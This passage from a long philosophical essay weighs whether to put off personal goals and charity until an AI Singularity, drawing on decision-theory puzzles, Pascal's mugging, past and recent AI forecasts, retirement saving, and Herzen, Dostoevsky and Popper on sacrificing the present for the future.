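In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI might itself end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. A Singularitarian would reply that the whole argument depends on this possibility. If a good Singularity arrives this century, the perils last one century, and Thorstad's formula values cutting the risk by a tenth at about 20 centuries if the later risk is 0.1 per cent and about 200 if it is 0.01 per cent.

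Thorstad argues in a separate paper that a Singularity is unlikely. According to Riley Harris's summary, he points out that ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Thorstad expects AI research to meet similar diminishing returns. But the chip figures end in 2014, long before AI systems could do much of the research themselves. The Singularitarian reply also requires only that a Singularity arrive before some other catastrophe and then keep people safe, even if it isn't especially fast.

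The last condition is the hardest to meet. A superintelligence might detect a dangerous pathogen in time, but it could also invent weapons nobody has thought of, and the safety it provides would have to last for thousands of centuries.

Fortunately for the Singularitarian, a person doesn't have to be confident that this will happen. Suppose she gives it one chance in ten that the yearly risk will fall to one in a million, and nine chances in ten that it will stay at one in a thousand. Her expected horizon is

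0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,900 years.

Averaging the two risks first would be a mistake, and gives an expected future of only about 1,100 years. Even a small chance of lasting safety makes the expected future very long, which is probably the best reply to the objection. But 99 per cent of those expected years come from the one-in-ten guess. If she had instead assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion years, her expected horizon would have been ten times longer, though based on a much less likely scenario.

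### Waiting for something that always improves

Waiting because things will be better later creates a difficulty even if the future is safe. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever, and asked when its owner should drink it (1983, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Whatever year she drinks it, she would have done better to wait another year. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it today.

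Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a related puzzle with a worse outcome in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more in Hell, and he accepts again. Because each new offer looks good, he keeps accepting and spends eternity in Hell.

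Arntzenius and colleagues first answer that he should have considered which later offers he was going to accept. If he can bind himself to a plan, he can take a thousand offers and then stop. No plan is best, because taking one more offer would always be better, but many plans are better than accepting forever. If he can't bind himself, and today's choice has no influence on tomorrow's, they hold that he may be perfectly rational at every step and still end in ruin, because he can't commit to stopping.

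The argument for waiting until after a Singularity doesn't establish when to stop waiting, because the same reasons would still apply the day after. If a superintelligence improves every year, the woman's savings could do more good next year than this year, and she would still have a very long time ahead of her. She would therefore have to decide now what would count as late enough.

The puzzle applies much more to her savings than to her cello playing. The wine's owner can drink it only once, so she loses nothing by waiting except the risk of never drinking it. A musician can play every year, so she loses a year of music for each year she waits.

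For a good that someone can use only once, a simple rule settles most cases. Let g be the rate at which the good improves each year and h the chance of losing it that year, through death, theft or decay. Waiting another year raises its expected value when

(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1,

or, for small rates, when g is greater than h. (The rule is standard arithmetic, though its use here is a reconstruction.) Waiting pays only while the rate of improvement exceeds the rate of loss. It is also worth looking more than a year ahead, since a wine that is dull for a decade may become superb in the next.

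Suppose the wine gains the same amount of quality each year, so that after t years it is worth t. Its proportional rate of improvement is then about 1/t, which keeps falling. If the owner has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, she should drink it after about 50 years, even though it would keep improving forever.

The rule gives a stranger answer if the wine improves by a steady 3 per cent a year. The improvement then exceeds the 2 per cent risk of dying every year, so under the rule she should never open the bottle. After 500 years, the wine's expected value to her is over 100 times what it was at the start, but she has only about one chance in 24,000 of being alive to taste it. This problem arises only when a steady percentage gain never ends, and few real goods improve like that.

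### A civilisation that sleeps until the universe cools

Computation might be deferred for a very long time, even after a Singularity. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider civilisations with more than a million years of technological development, which in effect had their Singularity long ago. They suggest that such a civilisation would still have a reason to wait, so it would aestivate, or sleep through the warm season, until the universe was much colder. This would also explain why we see no aliens.

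The argument starts from a limit on computing that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that each step can be undone, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The same energy is therefore enough for twice as many corrections at half the temperature.

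The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule would then power about 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. The Earth's mass, converted into energy, would then power more computation than the observable universe could now. They assume that nearly any goal, such as happiness or knowledge, benefits from more computation.

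Sandberg and colleagues also explain why the sleepers would be so patient. A civilisation that old has probably reduced its existential risks to a minimum and has mostly "seen it all". Its members could switch themselves off for the wait and experience it as an instant. They also know when to wake up, because the temperature eventually stops falling, and this spares them what the paper calls the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

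A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is huge, but it amounts to compound growth of only about one part in 20 billion per year. By the rule above, sleeping is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything stays below about one in 20 billion. A civilisation with a yearly risk of one in a billion would be extraordinarily safe by human standards, but it should still start computing at once.

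Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the gain doesn't exist. When a computer erases a bit, it has to move some entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the entropy would have to go into the background radiation, in which case the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the radiation's temperature. But the universe today is full of systems far from equilibrium that can absorb the entropy instead.

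An engine can use the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one to erase bits, with the entropy going into the colder body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that the civilisation would benefit from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Only the temperature gap between its matter and the cooling sky would then be left. In their model of that situation, a patient civilisation does far better than one that uses the gap as soon as it opens, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. Until then, it has reason to take control of more matter. The same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up order, including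 art on the scale of a galaxy.

Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly, and their thermodynamic point looks right. Their own model leaves out much of the real universe, and they say it is unclear whether a more realistic model would still give a reason to wait, even in the exhausted universe. The gain that seemed to justify the longest wait anyone has proposed came from counting energy, which was not the scarce resource.

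### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

With a long enough horizon, the value at stake can become so large that even a tiny chance of securing it is enough to decide what a person should do. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that the future contains 10²⁴ beings. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving that future is then worth 10,000 lives in expectation, more than most clinics could save.

Yudkowsky posed the problem in 2007 as a story about a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) rewrote it as a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises to use magic to reward Pascal if he hands over his wallet. This Pascal maximises expected value, counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and doesn't care about risk or delay.

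*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reproduces the calculation. A mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the money in his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise, so he expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics. The reward is finite and the probability is above zero, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, so the problem does not come from the standard puzzles about infinity.

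In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a modern pub, where a stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger appeals to the number of people who may live in the future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects whether they do, so his argument doesn't require magic.

Fanaticism means preferring a very unlikely but enormous good to a certain, modest one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for it by showing what a person has to accept to avoid it. Harris's summary of the paper gives the example of choosing how to donate £1,500. The money could buy mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, or fund a brain simulation project, which is very unlikely to work but could let valuable life continue almost indefinitely.

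One of Wilkinson's points is that fanaticism follows from trades that seem reasonable one at a time. Suppose a person would always accept a 1 per cent cut in her chance of winning if the prize became ten times larger. She starts with a certain good and trades a thousand times. Her chance is now about one in 23,000, and the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times what it was. Further trades make the chance as small as anyone likes. To avoid ending up there, she has to refuse one of the trades, although it is no worse than the one before. (She could also deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, but that is a high price.)

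She might say instead that value has an upper limit. Suppose a future with L trillion life-years is worth L / (L + 10), so that no future is worth more than 1. A thousand-year future for 8 billion people is worth 0.44 and a million-year future 0.999, so the second is only a little over twice as good. This limit lets her refuse the mugger. But someone guaranteed the million-year future would then refuse to exchange it for a 99.8 per cent chance of a future a trillion times longer, which seems absurdly cautious. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that such views, which they call timid, tend to require this extreme risk aversion and sometimes recommend long shots anyway.

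A limit on total value also makes present choices depend on history in odd ways. If extra happiness counts for less when there has already been a lot of it, the woman's choice between the clinic and a long shot could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson uses that example, and Beckstead and Thomas raise the same problem about remote regions of space and time.

The other obvious response is to ignore very small chances, such as those below one in a million. This makes a large difference depend on whether a probability is just above or just below the cutoff. It also goes wrong when many people act. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, an $8,000 donation reduces the risk by 8 in 100 billion, so the donor would ignore it. But 125,000 such donations together reduce the risk by one in 100,000, which is above the cutoff. If every donor reasoned this way, nobody would give, and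 the same reasoning would keep people from voting.

Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but so does accepting it. A person whose values have no limit, and who takes every small chance seriously, will face gambles with infinite expected value, and she should give up any finite amount of value to take them. Beckstead and Thomas call such views reckless and show that the problem extends well beyond expected-value reasoning.

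Robin Hanson proposed another solution, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes as a "leverage penalty". If 10²⁴ people will exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest. The probability that any one person is in that position should therefore shrink as the number of people at stake grows, roughly canceling the higher stakes. A Singularitarian claims to be in that position, so the penalty applies fully to him. Yudkowsky objected that it could make people dismiss such a claim even when they had good evidence for it. If some generation does build the first superintelligence, its members will have unusual influence, and they should be able to find that out.

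In practice, the best answer to the mugger is often that any choice has tiny chances of both very good and very bad effects. A child the clinic saves might grow up to prevent a war. The woman's donation might go to a laboratory that causes the disaster she fears. When the chances are as small as one in a quadrillion, nobody can tell which of these is more likely, and multiplying such guesses by the size of the future only makes their errors larger.

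### When the horizon is only centuries

The argument for deferral avoids much of this trouble if it relies on a shorter future and more familiar odds. For example, it could rely on a good Singularity giving each person 300 extra years, and on a serious research effort being able to lower the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 9.

A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year reduces an expected benefit of 300 years to about 260. The survival objection is therefore very weak here, because the benefit does not depend on anyone living for a million years. The risk would have to be several times higher to change the decision.

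The Pascal's mugging objection also has little force here. People buy smoke alarms and governments fund vaccines to achieve reductions in risk like a drop from 10 per cent to 9. One donor's share of that reduction may be minute, but so is one voter's share of an election, a comparison made on the EA Forum in defence of such work. The donor's small share matters because it is part of an effort that could plausibly succeed. The objection would still apply if the effort as a whole had only one chance in a billion of making a difference.

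The drawback of the shorter horizon is that, with only 300 years at stake, the case for skipping the clinic can rest entirely on an optimistic guess about her influence.

The objection about when to stop waiting still applies, because the rule compares yearly rates and doesn't depend on the horizon. An investor with thirty years to live can wait too long to spend her money, and so can a charity that keeps its fund growing for a better opportunity. For some people the rate of loss is so high that few improvements could make up for it. If one of the clinic's patients has a one-in-five chance of dying this year, waiting a year makes sense for him only if next year's treatment will be more than 25 per cent better.

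## What deferral costs if the Singularity is late, goes badly or never comes

Putting a goal off until after the Singularity works only if the Singularity comes while the person can still pursue the goal, and goes well enough to let her. The estimate that a 20-year wait takes only 2 per cent from a thousand-year future assumes both. Suppose the woman with the savings sees an 80 per cent chance of a Singularity in her lifetime, and a 50 per cent chance that it goes well if it comes. She then has a 40 per cent chance of a future in which she can return to the cello she put away. In the other 60 per cent of cases she never plays it again, unless she gives up waiting in time.

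### The early dates

People were predicting dates for human-level machines long before the Singularitarians. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. Because the list includes only failed predictions, it can't show how often forecasters are wrong, but it does show that able people have made confident predictions that came too early.

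In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010, or preferably 2005, as a deadline for beating nanotechnology. He said outright that it was not the most likely date, and he thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would develop at a more relaxed pace. A reader who arranged her life around 2010 was therefore treating a deadline as a forecast. The plan's method also changed almost at once. After the Singularity Institute opened, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete, since a small private team might now do what he had expected to need a whole industry.

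On 15 October 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he pictured the Singularity's arrival date as a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that world events went on more or less as usual and that the Singularity Institute existed.

The 5 per cent could mean two things. If it was the chance that the Singularity would arrive after 2020, Yudkowsky was at least 95 per cent sure it would have come by then, and he was badly wrong. If it was the height of the curve, meaning the chance of arrival in the single year 2020, a substantial chance could remain for later years. For example, a 2 per cent chance in 2020 that shrank by a tenth each year would leave another 18 per cent for later. But the day before, he had called planning for beyond 2030 "pretty silly" unless something like a nuclear war intervened, so he probably didn't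 have a long tail in mind.

That remark came from an argument over Yudkowsky's exercise of pretending that all one's work had to be done by 2008. Spike Jones, who expected the Singularity to take about 50 more years, had asked whether there was a term for people who make no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Yudkowsky protested that he knew how to plan for an eight-year cutoff but could plan for other futures too. He also tried to imagine nuclear wars, and wished he could move to Australia in case one happened.

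### Someone who was 25 in 2001

If the woman with the savings was 25 when she read those posts and took the curve as a plan for her life, she would be 32 to 34 at the peak. She would have stopped playing the cello, paid nothing into a pension, put off having children, and spent her evenings on the cause.

By the end of 2020 she was 44. If she had saved $5,000 a year from 25 to 65, at a return of 5 per cent above inflation, she would have retired with about $600,000. Starting at 45, she would have had to save about $18,000 a year to reach the same sum by 65. Few women can conceive at 45 without donated eggs, so she has probably lost the chance to have a genetic child. Delaying the cello has done the least harm. She is 50 now and may have thirty years left to play, though she will be learning with older hands.

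Her evenings may not have achieved much either. In his *Plan*, Yudkowsky expected AI to need a tremendous amount of brilliant design by hand, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The leading systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks with enormous computing power, which is much closer to the idea he rejected. Work towards a distant goal is more likely to rest on wrong assumptions about how people will reach it, so a late Singularity can reduce the value of the effort as well as lengthen the wait.

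She could reply that she was early rather than wrong. If a good Singularity comes in 2031 and gives her a thousand years, she will have lost 30 of them, or 3 per cent, and future medicine might let her have the child. Nobody can yet say she has lost the bet. But she took it expecting to know the result by her mid-thirties, and it has taken up her whole early adulthood.

### Waiting under a constant yearly chance

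A forecast with a peak at least lets her notice when it has failed. A forecast that gives the same chance of arrival every year does not. If that chance is a, the expected wait follows the same formula as humanity's expected survival under a constant yearly risk:

1 / a.

If a is 10 per cent, she expects to wait ten years. If nothing has happened by the time she is 35, or even 45, the expected wait is still ten years, so each year the case for waiting one more is as good as it was the year before. Even a twenty-year delay wouldn't be a great surprise, since she had a 12 per cent chance of waiting at least that long from the start.

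Only her age changes. At 25, with perhaps 55 years left, she has a 99.7 per cent chance of living to see the Singularity. At 75, with five years left, the chance is 41 per cent. The bet eventually gets worse, but by then she has little time left for anything else. Someone who never estimates a yearly chance can end up in the same position by moving the date back a year every year, so that it stays about a decade away.

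The way out is to admit doubt about a itself. Say she starts by giving even odds to a yearly chance of 10 per cent and one of 1 per cent, for an average of 5.5. Twenty uneventful years are much more likely at the lower rate, so by 2021 she should put the odds of the higher rate at only 13 per cent. Her yearly chance has then dropped to about 2.2 per cent, and her expected wait has risen from 55 years to 88. (The calculation uses nothing but the passing of time. What AI systems had learned to do by 2021 was also evidence, and it pointed the other way.)

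### Deferring everything, nothing or half

A simple reconstruction, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how the uncertain date affects the choice. The woman has forty years ahead of her, and a year in which she fully pursues her other goals is worth one point. If she gives them only half her free time, the year is worth 0.7, because she drops the least rewarding things first. The table includes only the points she collects before any Singularity, since what happens to her afterwards doesn't depend on whether she practised.

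| Outcome | Chance | Defers everything | Splits her time | Defers nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Singularity after 10 years | 40% | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Disaster after 10 years | 20% | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| No Singularity within 40 years | 40% | 0 | 28 | 40 |
| Average | | 0 | 15.4 | 22 |

Deferring everything comes last in every row, even when the Singularity arrives early and goes well. Only what her work achieves could justify it. Let W be the expected value of that work, in the same points, if she gives it all her free time, and assume that half the time achieves half as much. Splitting then beats deferring nothing if W is above 13.2, and deferring everything beats splitting only if W is above 30.8.

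If she knew that a good Singularity would arrive in exactly ten years, those thresholds would be 6 and 14. With W at 20, a woman who is sure of the date should defer everything, and a woman who is unsure should split her time. The difference comes from the long row at the bottom of the table. If she decides in advance to stop deferring after 15 years, she recovers 25 of the 40 points in that row, and the average loss from deferring everything falls from 22 to 12. This works for the cello but not for having children, which she would have had to do during those 15 years.

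Splitting her time does well only because half her time is worth 0.7 of a point. If it were worth half a point, splitting would always score midway between the two extremes, so one of them would be at least as good.

### Aaronson's reasons for carrying on

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argued for deferring almost nothing. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson shared the hope, and said that if a button would end loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds before lunging for it. But he denied that the possibility of a Singularity removed the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime.

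His main reason came from his own field, where researchers can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody will have to answer first anyway, and not to say how long the original will take, because even the greatest mathematicians could not tell how far away the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was. He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. Yudkowsky's abandoned Interim logic is a fair example.

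Aaronson also drew on the Doomsday Argument, which holds that if civilisations typically grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people will live shortly before the end, so nobody should be surprised to be living then. He used it only to temper optimism about "glorious post-Singularity years". Based on his limited experience of AI research, he would, if forced to guess, put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away.

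Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five. Yudkowsky was right to dispute Aaronson's guess of centuries, which is very hard to defend now that AI has helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics. But his reply also counts against his own 2001 curve, because if nobody could time such a breakthrough, he had no grounds for placing it within a span of about fifteen years.

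One of Aaronson's reasons doesn't depend on when the Singularity comes. He thought a few people should devote their lives to it, as others should to asteroid collisions, and that their work reduced the need for everyone else to do the same. A commenter, Mitchell Porter, agreed about dividing the labour but thought humanity couldn't put off dealing with advanced technology until it had achieved universal well-being. He told Aaronson to ask himself what mattered most and where he could best contribute. Neither view requires everyone to put other goals aside.

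### Forecasts that came out too slow

In the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the Singularitarians' mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

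Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He explains that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent speedup would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

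Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about right, at 40 per cent compared with an actual score of 40.7, but it was too low by about 13 points on a test of computer use and by 20 on a cybersecurity test. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario.

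There is now some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speedup.

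Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

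Even this evidence leaves someone planning her life with a wide range of possible timelines. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate would take nearly eight at 1.3 times that rate, five at double and little more than three at triple. She also learns nothing from the evidence about whether the outcome will be good. Faster research could make the outcome worse if people have less time to find mistakes.

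Expecting the Singularity later than it arrives also does harm, but to different goals. A woman who expected it in 2054 might have deferred none of her music and planned to start work on AI safety in 2040, after a career in something else. If a good Singularity comes in 2030, she has already had years of music and can have more, but she has lost the chance to influence how the Singularity went.

### Savings, study and children

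Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), now expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with today's methods. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, a public bet on his own forecast. He thinks it more likely than not "that we don't have a decade".

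According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk said in January that nobody should worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots will have ended scarcity. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes him from the same interview as saying "We're in the singularity." If he is right, the Singularity can arrive years before its benefits do, and a person who has deferred her goals needs the benefits.

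Saved money is useless to the dead and unnecessary amid abundance, so the chances of the two outcomes add together as a reason to save less, though not to save nothing. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, a LessWrong thread that Annapurna (2026) began in November, a commenter called Ustice wrote that someone with an 80 per cent chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 per cent. At 5 per cent above inflation, a dollar saved at 25 grows to about seven by 65. A 20 per cent chance of having seven dollars is worth $1.40, so a young saver still comes out ahead on average. A dollar saved at 50 only doubles by 65, so the same chance is worth about 40 cents and the saver loses money on average.

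The average also understates how much she would need the money if she turned out to be wrong. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, notes that a non-saver gives up the employer's matching contributions and that the average American retiree's Social Security cheque is $2,095 a month. StanislavKrym, another commenter in the LessWrong thread, raised the possibility that AI will leave some people in a permanent underclass, which would give those who see it coming more reason than usual to save, so that they can stay out of it.

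In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese replies to Musk that people have to decide how much to save while they are still earning, before they know what rent or care will cost. AI might cut a household's bills by 100 dirhams a month while fewer shifts cut its pay by 400. Varghese would keep saving until someone can say how much cheaper housing will be or how large the new income will be and, in the case of Musk's proposed "universal high income", which country will pay it.

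Someone who expects abundance can put off pleasures such as playing the cello, but someone who expects disaster should enjoy them now. A 50 per cent chance of surviving ten years amounts to a risk of dying of about 6.7 per cent a year. By the rule for the ageing wine, a once-only pleasure is then worth postponing only if it improves by more than about 7 per cent a year, and few trips to Venice improve that fast. StanislavKrym objected that rushing through a list of lifetime ambitions makes no sense unless superintelligence will take away one of the opportunities, but a person in Soares's position expects that it will.

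Soares describes a different use of the time. He cites an essay by C. S. Lewis, which says that if the atomic bomb comes, people should be playing tennis rather than cowering when it does. Soares would rather they were lobbying for nuclear non-proliferation treaties. His dominant goal is still about the Singularity, but he wants to prevent it.

Study is harder to classify because it is usually an investment and sometimes a pleasure. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports on a student who left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks). If a degree is valuable only for the forty-year career that follows, a high risk of disaster within four years removes much of the reason for it. So does an AI that takes over the work the degree prepares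 people for, even if nobody dies. But a student who enjoys the courses or needs them to work on AI safety gets part of the value before graduation, and one whose university would take her back loses less by leaving if her forecast is wrong.

People deciding when to have children risk losing far more by expecting the Singularity too early than by expecting it too late. A couple who wait for it until they are 45 may not be able to have a baby, while a couple who have one at 34 and meet a good Singularity at 35 can still do nearly everything they had put off for the baby's sake. The decision is harder for a couple who expect disaster, because enjoying parenthood before it comes means starting a life that they believe will probably be short.

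## Whether the argument licenses neglect of present suffering

When the woman with the savings gives up the cello, a pension or the chance of a child, she bears the loss from her own gamble, but if she passes over the clinic, the patients bear it. Some of them will die before any Singularity, so even a good one would come too late for them. Critics who call this neglect make at least four different complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

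### Those who die first get nothing back

People often accept pain now for a benefit later, as when someone has a tooth pulled so they can eat without pain. In such cases the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, extends this reasoning to a whole society, so a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this ignores the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that there are only separate people, each with one life, and no larger being that suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain.

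The word "deferral" obscures this difference because it suggests someone who waits and later gets what they waited for. That describes the cello player, but not a patient who dies next March or a hen that spends its short life in a cage.

Rawls and Nozick do not straightforwardly condemn the woman, though. Nozick used the separateness of persons to defend limits on what people may do to one another, such as using one person for someone else's benefit. The woman fails to help the patients rather than using them, and Nozick held that nobody may force her to help. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society rather than private gifts. He also accepted that benefits between generations flow only one way, yet he asked each generation to save something for the next, with poor generations saving less than rich ones. Their objection has more force against a government that closes clinics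 to pay for AI research.

The separateness of persons can still matter to her if it leads her to compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $8,000 spent on bednets saves about two people, giving each roughly 50 more years of life. The same money spent on AI risk raises the chance of success by 8 in 100 billion. If success would give 8 billion people a thousand extra years each, her donation gives each of them an expected two and a half seconds or so. Those seconds add up to 640 life-years, compared with 100 from the nets. But each of the two people who would lose 50 years has a much stronger claim than anyone who would lose two and a half seconds.

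A Singularitarian can answer that nobody would receive two and a half seconds. Her donation will almost certainly change nothing, but if it does make a difference, 8 billion people get a thousand years each, so each of them has more at stake than either patient. Ordinary safety work has the same structure. Repairing a bridge only slightly reduces each driver's risk, yet few people think a city should delay the repair until its hospitals have no patients left to treat.

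He can also point out that every choice of cause leaves someone without help or compensation. If she pays for the clinic, the next district still has none, and a donor who buys bednets passes over people with cancer. So the lack of compensation alone can't show that giving to superintelligence is worse. The patients' better complaint is that she gave up a fairly certain benefit to them for a very uncertain benefit to others.

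### Sacrificing the present to a promised future

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen attacked a similar promise in *From the Other Shore* (1850), written after he watched the failed workers' rising in Paris in June 1848. *Alexander Herzen's radical liberalism* (2022) reproduces the main passage, in which a speaker in one of Herzen's dialogues asks for whom people are working if progress is the goal. He compares progress to Moloch, a god who demanded human sacrifice. This Moloch draws back as the exhausted workers approach and tells them that everything will be beautiful after they are dead. The speaker asks whether living people must be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". He calls an infinitely remote end "a trap" and says an end should at least be the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

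In *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, Togawa warns against simply identifying the realist speaker in Herzen's *From the Other Shore* with Herzen himself. But Isaiah Berlin, in his introduction to the book, describes it as mainly an attack on the supposed duty to sacrifice oneself or others to an abstraction such as Progress or Humanity.

The early Singularitarians did not think their goal was infinitely remote. Yudkowsky's curve peaked at 2008 to 2010, so a thirty-year-old working toward the Singularity could expect to live to enjoy it. Herzen's complaint becomes fairer when the date keeps moving back. It also fits the Singularitarian, who at least enjoys the work, better than it fits the patient, whose death does not support the project as a caryatid supports a floor. Although the difference may not comfort him, dying while the Singularitarians work on something else is less like exploitation than being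 worked to death.

Ivan Karamazov makes a more radical protest in *Rebellion*, a chapter of Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*. He tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about adults who tortured children, and considers the religious hope that all suffering will finally make sense in a universal harmony. Ivan says he hasn't suffered merely to "manure the soil of the future harmony for somebody else". He wants to see the harmony himself, even if he has to rise from the dead to do so.

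So far, compensation might satisfy him. But then he says he would refuse to join in the praise even if he were there and felt moved to. In his view, nothing later can undo the child's suffering, and not even the child's mother has the right to forgive the torturer on the child's behalf. He therefore returns his ticket. He asks whether Alyosha would make everyone happy at last if it required torturing one baby to death, and Alyosha says no.

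Ivan's bargain differs from the woman's choice because his harmony requires the torture. Building a superintelligence doesn't require anyone to go without a clinic, except that the woman can't spend the same money on both. Refusing Ivan's bargain saves the baby, but refusing to work on superintelligence doesn't by itself save any patients. Yudkowsky would add that 150,000 people will die tomorrow either way, and that he wants to stop the deaths rather than find a meaning in them, which puts him on Ivan's side in that respect.

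Ivan's protest does count against one claim an advocate might make, that it will all have been worth it. A good future could show that she chose well, but it wouldn't compensate the patients who died.

The philosopher Karl Popper turned the same worry into political advice. In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, he told reformers to fight concrete evils directly instead of pursuing an ideal society. They should fight poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. He also anticipated the argument that a long future justifies present sacrifice. One generation's misery, he argued, must never be a mere means to the happiness of later ones, no matter how much happiness is promised or how many generations would enjoy it. Every generation is transient, so the same principle would sacrifice each future generation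 to the one after it.

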